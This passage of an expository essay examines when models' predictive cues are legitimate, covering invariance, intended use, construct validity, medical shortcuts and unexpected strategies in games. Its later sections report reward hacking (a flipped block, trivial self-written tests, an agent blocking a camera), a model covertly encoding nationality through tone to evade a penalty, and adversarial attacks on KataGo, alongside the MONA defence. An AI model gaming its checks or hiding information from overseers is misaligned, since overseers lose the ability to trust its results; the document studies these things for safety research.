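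The evidence for hidden confounders in the real data is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found that the inputs, the outcomes and the relations between them all differ across environments. A shifting confounder would produce these differences, but other changes could too. For instance, the researchers mention that states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, and such a rule is part of the mechanism that determines the outcome.

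### Stability and intervention

A weaker requirement is that the link between the cue and the outcome be stable, whichever one causes the other. In the diabetes task, heart disease and health insurance are both effects of diabetes, but they differ in this respect. Diabetes damages blood vessels in much the same way from one state to another, so heart disease should remain a fairly good cue. The link to health insurance depends on how people pay for treatment, and a law that insured everyone would erase it.

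The philosopher James Woodward's work helps to separate this demand from causation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that $X$ causes $Y$ if $Y$ would change under some intervention that changes $X$ and doesn't affect $Y$ by another route. A relation is invariant if it still holds under such interventions, and invariance comes in degrees. For example, the length of a spring depends on the weight hanging from it, but the usual formula fails once the spring has been stretched too far. In later work, Woodward uses "stability" for a further property, how widely a causal relation holds as background circumstances vary.

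A predictor needs a link to the outcome that holds across the circumstances in which people will use it, whether or not that link is causal. The amount of light at night predicts the tide month after month, though changing the light would not move the water. Class size does affect learning in Tennessee, but the size of the effect does not carry over to California, so this link fails the requirement even though it is causal.

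Arjovsky and colleagues connect the two ideas more closely. They treat invariance as the main feature of causation, and they point to laws of physics for which it is hard to say what causes what. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas without singling out one of them as the effect, yet it holds across experiments. A model could legitimately use any three of these quantities to predict the fourth.

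The cue has to be a cause when people intend to change it in order to change the outcome. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates. A model may predict births well from the number of storks, but a government could not raise the birth rate by breeding storks. Predicting an outcome and changing it are harder to separate when people respond to the model. If an insurer set its prices by a harmless effect of a disease, customers would have a reason to change the effect without treating the disease, and the cue would stop predicting the disease.

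### What if only this had been different?

Developers often test a model by changing one thing in the input that should not matter. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this practice into a definition. Let $Z$ be the thing that should not influence the prediction, such as the genre of a film, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had stayed the same. They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant when switching $Z$ from one value to another never changes its output, so that

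$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. Unlike the invariance behind IRM, this concerns single inputs, and a developer can pursue it with data from only one environment.

Nobody can observe the same review written about a different film, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences they could observe in ordinary data. These consequences depend on the causal direction.

| Task | Causal direction | What must hold for an invariant predictor |
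|---|---|---|
| Predict a film's star rating $Y$ from a review, ignoring genre $Z$ | The reviewer's rating shapes the text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Predict how helpful readers find a review $Y$, ignoring its sentiment $Z$ | The text influences the readers' votes, and a confounder links votes to sentiment | $f(X) \perp Z$ |

In the first task, fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings. A perfect predictor would then also predict higher ratings for romantic comedies, so its output should be independent of genre only among films with the same true rating. In the second task, books may attract both cheerful reviews and generous votes. The output of a predictor that uses only the parts of the text unaffected by sentiment will then be independent of sentiment overall, but not necessarily among reviews with the same number of votes.

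Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a training penalty and tested both on BERT. In one experiment, they used data where the label shapes the text and replaced common words such as "the" with odd variants that carried information about $Z$. Changing these words altered as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the penalty that matched the data's causal structure, and at least 2.8% with the other. On real product reviews of the same causal type, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. When predicting helpfulness votes, an ordinary model did worse than chance once the link between sentiment and votes had reversed. The matching penalty made models more robust but somewhat less accurate on familiar data.

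The method also helped with the negation words in MNLI. The people who built that collection wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the label influences the text. Only the penalty for that causal direction improved results on the worst-affected groups of sentences. A developer who assumed that the text influences the label would have concluded that the method does not work.

Counterfactual invariance can still discard good information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Because sentiment influences the detail, a predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment must ignore the detail. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor can lose information that is useful in every environment. The definition also works only after someone has named $Z$, so it can't be used to find a cue that nobody suspects. Veitch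 and colleagues leave the choice of $Z$ to the analyst, and note that using genre to predict sentiment may be reasonable in one application and not in another.

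## Does the cue serve the intended use?

Under counterfactual invariance, the user must decide what should not influence a prediction, just as the user must choose the environments for the test of stability. A fourth view makes that choice the criterion, so a cue is legitimate or illegitimate only relative to a use. Bell and Wang come close to this view when they write that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user expects.

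The view is empty unless "use" means something definite. A use has four parts, and changing any one of them can change the status of a cue:

- The decision is what someone will do differently because of the model's output, such as admitting a patient.
- The population is the group of cases about which someone will make that decision.
- The setting includes the equipment, the staff and the customs of the place.
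- The time covers both the moment at which the output has to be ready and the period over which people will rely on it.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to the hospital and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. One of the methods learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

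Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than average. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that it more than offset the added risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the project's doctors also suggested that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

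Caruana names a use for which the pattern is sound. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths, set its prices and reserve money for the care of survivors will do better with a model that takes asthma into account. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs a different quantity. If $Y_t = 1$ means that the patient dies when treated in way $t$, the two users need

$$P(Y_{\text{usual care}} = 1 \mid \text{asthma}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y_{\text{home}} = 1 \mid \text{asthma}) - P(Y_{\text{hospital}} = 1 \mid \text{asthma}).$$

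Suppose 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and 10% of other patients die. The insurer's forecast of 5% is right. The doctor needs to know the 20% figure, but the records can't show it if every asthma patient in them went to intensive care. A model that ranks patients by recorded risk will put asthma patients among the first to send home.

Of the other criteria, only the test of human-likeness would have flagged this cue, and it would have flagged it for the insurer too. If hospitals everywhere treat asthma patients aggressively, the pattern holds in every hospital. Asthma even causes survival here, indirectly, because it leads doctors to give the treatment that prevents death.

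The 1990s project decided not to use its neural networks, although they had clearly outperformed logistic regression, the standard statistical method, on one dataset. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they did not know what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few curves for pairs of features, so that people can inspect and edit each one. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also lowered the risk for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons, and nobody had noticed those patterns in the original study. An expert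 can delete such a curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana advises against dropping asthma from the data before training, presumably because the model would then learn the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. But the expert has to rely on medical knowledge to redraw the curve, since the data do not show how high it should be. The edit may also make the model look less accurate on old records, which the original curve fits.

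Another of the model's cues depends on doctors' habits. Patients had a lower risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a substance that builds up when the kidneys fail. Doctors seem not to have ordered the test for people who looked healthy, so a missing test is a good sign only until the hospital starts testing everyone.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

If doctors had sent asthma patients home, the mistake would have shown up in the figures, because patients with low predicted risk would have started to die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the harm can also stay hidden. In its example, a cancer center wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because the side effects are unpleasant. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest.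 The model uses tumor growth rate, since patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumors, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. When everyone received treatment, the model separated a group with 70% survival from one with 40%. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumors go untreated, and their survival falls to 20%. The model now separates the two groups better than before because its use has shortened these patients' lives.

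Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this can happen for a model with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. They used the AUC to measure how well the model ranks patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

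| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

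A rise in accuracy is a bad sign in half of the cases. Requiring the predicted probabilities to match the observed frequencies both before and after deployment doesn't help either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a model that meets this requirement has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for the decision. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the paper's other evidence comes from simulations, so the paper does not show how often such harm occurs. It does show that accuracy on past patients, even at other hospitals, can't establish that a cue serves a treatment decision.

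### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictive value, the share of its positive answers that were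 right, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without.

An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The overall figure did not show this because most of the test cases had already been treated. The paper calls such unlabeled subgroups within a class "hidden stratification."

A drain is useful evidence for counting past cases of pneumothorax in an archive, though it is imperfect because doctors also drain fluid from the chest. It comes too late to help an emergency department find new cases, since a doctor inserts it only after the diagnosis. If the network is used to check whether a treated lung has expanded again, all of the patients may have a drain. The drain then can't distinguish patients whose lung has expanded from those whose lung hasn't, and a network that relies on it would report a pneumothorax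 in all of them.

The gap in accuracy alone does not prove that the network used drains, because treated cases might be easier to recognize for other reasons. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence from two datasets. Its pneumothorax model was more confident when a drain was present, in both men and women, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. A more visible lung collapse does not easily explain the higher confidence in patients without the condition, though these patients may differ in other ways.

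Not every gap of this kind matters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a network that sorted X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware, such as screws, and 0.76 for worn joints, a wider gap than the one for drains. The researchers considered this gap unlikely to affect patients, because joint wear is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

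The drains still complicate evaluation. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that positive labels on post-treatment images affect how to interpret the share of cases a model finds. It therefore repeats its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax. Another remedy is to report results separately for images with and without devices, as *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* does. For cloudy areas in the lung, unaided radiologists found 78.4% of cases when a medical device was visible and 90.2% when none was. The software alone found 100% of cases with a device visible and 96.7% without. An average over all the images would have hidden that the radiologists, but not the software, found a smaller share of cases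 when a device was visible.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the problem of relevance long before machine learning, because a person can also do well on a test for the wrong reasons. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls the attribute a test is supposed to reflect, such as anxiety or intelligence, a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so testers have to argue from a pattern of evidence that the scores reflect it, and construct validity is the strength of that argument.

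In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. If the tester claims only that the test predicts sweating, the correlation is enough evidence. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more, because the scores might reflect academic ambition instead. That claim would be better supported if the scores also correlated with friends' ratings of tenseness and with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals.

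*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can fail. With construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. With construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the scores. This can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a history exam because its language is difficult, or too easy, as when "extraneous clues in item or task formats" let people answer correctly without the ability being tested. A model that uses a shortcut is doing nearly the same thing as those test-takers, and a chest drain is an example of such a clue.

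A simple model shows why repeating a test does not reveal the problem. If the construct $C$, the irrelevant influence $I$ and random error $E$ add up to the score and are unrelated to one another, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \operatorname{Var}(C) + \operatorname{Var}(I) + \operatorname{Var}(E).$$

Suppose the three parts contribute 50%, 40% and 10% of the variation in test scores. People who take the test twice will get similar scores because 90% of the variation is stable, but only 50% of the variation reflects the construct. Similarly, a shortcut can produce excellent results on one test set after another.

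Messick argues that what counts as relevant in a test depends on how its scores are used. If a job requires both knowledge of a subject and good reading, an employer who only wants to predict job performance can accept a test that depends on both. If the employer interprets the score as a measure of knowledge, the demand on reading makes that interpretation invalid. Messick concludes that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, not to the test. He also admits that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers had adopted as a goal. Shepard (2016) concludes that researchers should organize validation around particular uses.

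AI researchers have recently used these ideas to judge benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists spurious correlations and unintended shortcuts among what can distort a benchmark. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies both of Messick's terms to experiments on whether AI helps people work. The measured outcome may cover only the part of the work that the AI makes easier, or fluent and wordy answers may raise the scores without anyone becoming more skilled.

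For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Bean and colleagues advise developers to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". For example, an exam written for people without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. The review also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required a particular output format, which can be difficult in itself. Developers can test formatting separately and let the model try again.

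In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. On BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, the ranking by accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report for a new model. The correlation is a good reason to check what BBQ's questions require. It doesn't prove that BBQ measures reasoning, since the bias tests often disagreed with one another and may rest on different ideas of bias.

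### Intended purpose and intended use in law

Regulators also judge a product relative to a use, and the law says whose intention counts.

| Law | Term | Definition in brief |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Intended purpose | "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" |
| EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) | Intended purpose | the use intended "according to the data supplied by the manufacturer" |
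| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for devices | Intended use | "the objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling" |

The AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", as the provider describes them in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Medical Device Regulation relies on the label, the instructions, the advertising and the clinical evaluation. In the United States, the FDA can consider the product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as the company's words. Since 2021, its rules have stated that a company does not intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. The FDA also distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which name the disease and the patients.

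These definitions cover most aspects of a use, but they apply to products, not cues, and none of them forbids software from using chest drains as a cue. They matter for cues because they determine which claim the evidence has to support. If a manufacturer sells software for finding untreated pneumothorax, a test set in which 80% of the cases have drains is poor evidence that it works. The AI Act comes closest to addressing this, because it requires the data for high-risk systems to take account of the setting where people will use them.

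A company could still try to excuse a shortcut by describing the purpose narrowly. The AI Act limits this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the stated purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behavior. A warning in the manual that the software works only for patients with drains does not remove the risk if emergency doctors will predictably use it for everyone.

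### Cues that are accurate and harmful

A cue can help a model do its task and still do harm, as when a filter for toxic comments relies on mentions of minority groups. Suppose that such a mention is five times as common in abusive posts as in harmless ones, and that the other words of a post suggest a 15% chance of abuse. If the mention and the other words are independent within each kind of post, the mention raises the odds to

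$$5 \times \frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 0.88,$$

which is a probability of 47%. A filter that blocks everything above 40% will remove the post, but it will let through a post with the same wording that mentions no group. The probability is correct. Even so, 53% of the posts that the filter removes on these grounds are harmless, and many of their authors may belong to the group that the filter should protect. As Bell and Wang recount, Dias Oliva and colleagues found in 2021 that toxicity detectors often rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

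Whether the mention of a group is an irrelevant cue depends on what the score is for. If the score is supposed to measure how abusive a post is, Messick would call the mention's effect construct-irrelevant variance, because being about a group does not make a post abusive. If a platform only wants to predict which posts its moderators will remove, the mention is informative, and ignoring it may lower average accuracy. The complaint is then about who bears the errors, which average accuracy does not measure.

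The difference between harm and relevance is clearer in other cases. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so models trained to recognize hair color tend to use gender as a cue. Gender is irrelevant to the task, but Bell and Wang think this error is unlikely to do much harm. The growth rate of a tumor is highly relevant to survival, but relying on it harmed the patients in the radiotherapy example. When someone asks an image generator for a nurse, a picture of a woman reflects that most nurses are women, but a long series of such pictures reinforces a stereotype. People can't use accuracy to decide whether the generator should depict the world as it is or as they would like it to be.

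Messick made a related distinction in testing. If a group gets low scores because the test is flawed, the problem is one of measurement, but if valid scores are used with bad consequences, it is one of social policy. He had argued earlier, in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), that science can establish whether a test measures what it should, but that whether to use it for a given purpose is an ethical question. Shepard objects to the grid Messick later built from such distinctions because it led people to separate aspects of validity that belong together. The toxicity filter example partly supports her objection, since judging whether the filter's scores are valid requires first deciding what the platform should remove.

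### Vague, contested and revised intentions

A weakness of the criterion is that people often don't know exactly what they intend. Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions in the benchmark papers they reviewed were contested, because the thing measured had many possible definitions or no clear one. "Detect pneumothorax" is also vague, since it doesn't specify whether treated cases count.

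But the intended use only has to be clear enough to settle whether the cue in question serves it. The hospital doesn't need to describe every feature of a collapsed lung to say that it wants to find patients who still need treatment, which rules out the drain as a cue. Bean and colleagues suggest that when there is no agreed definition, developers can at least state what does not count, for example that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. Finding a strange cue often leads developers to ask the question that makes a vague purpose precise.

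The question is harder when people want different things from the model. A platform may want to remove as much abuse as possible, while the people whose posts are removed want fewer mistakes. Judging the cue by its intended use doesn't resolve that conflict, but it does show that they disagree about the purpose, which more data about the cue will not settle. Bell and Wang mention a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that parties with different interests, including developers and users, should define the tests a model must pass. Someone must still decide what happens when a model passes one party's test and fails another's.

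Intentions can also change after a discovery. If a developer finds that a model relies on an unexpected cue and then redefines the task so that the cue belongs to it, the criterion seems to excuse anything. Yet some revisions of this kind are among the successes of science. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first judged by touch. The height of a column of mercury agreed roughly with what people felt, and at that stage touch was the standard by which to judge the thermometer. Later, people trusted the thermometer over their own skin, and for good reasons:

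1. Different observers got the same reading.
2. The readings revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as a nearly constant melting point for each material.
3. A theory of moving particles eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand.

A developer who wants to treat a strange cue as a discovery rather than an error needs the same kind of evidence, beyond the test score that drew attention to the cue. For example, a pattern in a scan might predict later illness better than the radiologists' labels do. Cronbach and Meehl's other example, intelligence testing, is less reassuring. Psychologists first trusted intelligence tests because the results agreed with teachers' judgments, but by 1955 they would believe a high test score over three teachers who thought the child stupid. Whether that change was as well justified depends on how much independent evidence supported the tests.

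Under this criterion, asthma is a legitimate cue for an insurer that profits from using it, in the limited sense that it supports the forecast. Critics may worry that this makes any profitable cue legitimate. But the criterion doesn't imply that insurers ought to charge people according to their illnesses, which is a question about the use rather than the cue. Critics who want "legitimate" to mean "morally acceptable" need a separate argument based on harm.

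A cue can raise accuracy without serving the intended use. Predictions based on the tumor's growth rate were accurate but led to bad treatment decisions. Relying only on a correlation is also risky when conditions change. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks and cares only whether the score predicts success in the job. That is reasonable while the job and the applicants stay the same, but if either changes, the employer has no basis for a prediction without some idea of what the test measures.

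## Unexpected strategies in games, proofs and agent tasks

Board games are a good place to study unexpected strategies because their rules stay the same and state exactly what counts as success. A strategy is a decision rule that produces a series of actions instead of a single label. The final score shows whether the strategy worked, but it is harder to say what else can be concluded from it.

### Move 37

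In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to control more of the board and can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself.

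On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's on the side toward the center. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections of the move from people at DeepMind. David Silver, who was in Seoul, says that players learn from a young age to make a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In London, where Marc Lanctot was watching, the colleague explaining the game to the room stopped, taken aback, and the group spent the next hour or two guessing at the plan behind the move.

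Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move at 1 in 10,000. Lee resigned after 211 moves. Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

A move's rarity doesn't show whether it is good, since most moves that people rarely play are bad. (Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.) Move 37 was valid because it was legal and the only aim in Go is to win, so there was no further intention it could have violated. AlphaGo didn't try to win by a large margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Commentators took some of its later moves for blunders, but it may have been giving up points it didn't need.

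A single win is weak evidence that one particular move was good. The professional player An Younggil called Lee's reply to Move 37 "exquisite" and thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the end. Other players later took up the idea, which is better evidence, and Silver says they now consider such a move reasonable.

### The same inventiveness with a faulty objective

Another learning system was trained to stack a red Lego block on a blue one with a robot arm. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on top of another. The system learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking.

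*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to define specification gaming as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call it reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues, who also work at DeepMind, had collected about 60 cases. They argue that the same inventiveness produced Move 37 and the flipped block. Whether people want the new solutions an inventive system finds depends on whether its objective is right. They place the two examples at opposite ends of a spectrum and say they have no objective way of telling such solutions apart.

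Nobody could tell whether the robot arm failed when it flipped the block instead of stacking it by studying only the arm and its score, because the answer depends on what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers can want different things. A researcher testing a learning algorithm may be pleased that it found a new way to get the reward, while someone who wants stacked blocks would consider the flip a failure.

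The designers could repair this objective by also requiring the red block to be the right way up and in line with the top of the blue one, but such conditions are easy to forget until a system violates them. In a boat-racing game, designers gave an agent extra points for hitting green blocks along the course, to help it learn. It went around in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a flaw in the simulated physics allowed. Dharna and colleagues treat the first case as an error in the score and the second as an error in the environment, though they add that the boundary is fuzzy because the score and the environment both help to define the task.

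Krakovna and colleagues note that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss, so the worse one may come closer to what the designer intended.

### Discovery or exploited error

People could see what was wrong with the flipped block, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) considers strategies that people can't follow at all. If a system does something incomprehensible and gets a high reward, it may have found a good strategy that humans never discovered. Or the strategy may be bad, but so unlike anything the designers considered that the reward is wrong for it. In Go, the reward is exact, which rules out the second explanation. In most other tasks the reward isn't exact, and *MONA* doesn't assume that people can work out which explanation is right, or even notice that they need to.

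Their proposal is to train systems so that they don't learn such strategies in the first place. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose the action $a_i$ in each situation $s_i$ that maximizes the immediate reward plus all the later rewards it can expect:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. Because of the sum, a reward at the end reinforces every earlier step that helped to bring it about, including steps that make no sense to an observer. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the sum and maximizes only

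$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later without seeing its results. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

The simplest of their three experiments takes place on a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one block into the hole, and the task ends when the camera detects it there. The agent gets 1 point for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. It can cheat by pushing a block in front of the camera first, then putting both blocks into the hole. The second block increases its total reward unless the detour takes 100 or more extra steps. The agent learned this trick with ordinary training but not with MONA, because blocking the camera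 earns no immediate reward and was not part of the plan behind the approval.

In another experiment, a language model had to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its score rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA got a lower score but wrote better code. The setting was rather artificial, because the researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for learning.

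In the remaining experiment, the forbidden cue was a loan applicant's nationality. A model had to rewrite loan applications so that they did not reveal it, then approve or reject each one based on its own rewrite. In the invented data, nationality always agreed with the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. Its rewrites never mentioned nationality, but it had learned to convey it through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

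The penalty for mentioning nationality may not be why the model hid the cue. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still used the hidden code. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training.

The overseer's approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how well a fixed copy of the model did with each rewrite, the hidden code came back. This restriction can also keep a model from learning good strategies. They say that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, since no overseer would have foreseen its value. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and consider it most useful when people can't reliably judge outcomes and don't trust their own ability to spot bad steps. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take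 only one step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test.

MONA is similar to requiring a model to use only cues that humans would use, but it is less strict because the overseer only has to recognize that a step is good, not be able to think of it. Even this weaker requirement would rule out good moves in Go without any benefit, but that loss may be worth it for a system that can tamper with its own camera.

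### Winning without mastering the game

An exact reward reliably shows whether a program has won, but a program can beat every human without having mastered the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with no knowledge of Go but could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

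Their first adversary trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. It claimed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under KataGo's scoring rules, which are meant for computers, the scattered stones stayed on the board and prevented KataGo from counting the area around them. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them before counting, so by human standards the adversary won on a technicality. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules, so passing was a real mistake.

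Wang and colleagues next prevented KataGo from passing too early and repeated the attack. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, winning in a way that would count under any rules.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Early passing blocked? | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | Yes | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 95.7% |
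| 10 million | No | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions. Yet the adversary that beats it loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the adversary's strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo seems to have learned a shortcut, in the sense used for image networks, for judging which groups of stones are safe. Its rule works in the positions that come up when KataGo plays itself, which is how it produced its training data. The rule fails for large rings of stones, which presumably seldom came up in those games. Self-play did not expose the flaw, even though the rules of Go are exact, KataGo played an enormous number of games, and its opponent was always as strong as KataGo itself.

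The ring attack is also an unexpected strategy found by a machine, and it is as valid as Move 37 under the rules of Go. Players have found AlphaGo's ideas useful against all kinds of opponents, so people can learn something about Go from them. The ring attack fails against an average club player, so what people learn from it is about KataGo and similar programs. Trying a strategy against different opponents, like testing an image model in different hospitals, shows whether it works beyond the setting where it was found.

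KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the December 2023 version still lost 65% of its games to a new ring attack. The May 2024 version, trained on more such positions, lost 56% of its games to another attack, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. Both rates are lower than the original ones, so the training helped. But the attacks differed mainly in the shape of the stones inside the ring, which hardly affects correct play and gives human players no trouble. KataGo had apparently learned to recognize particular shapes without learning the general principle.

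### Proofs that a machine can check

A win in Go shows that a series of moves worked against one opponent, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case, so no counterexample can turn up later. If the proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can verify that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic.

Hassabis calls AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. AlphaProof combines language models with the learning and search methods of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

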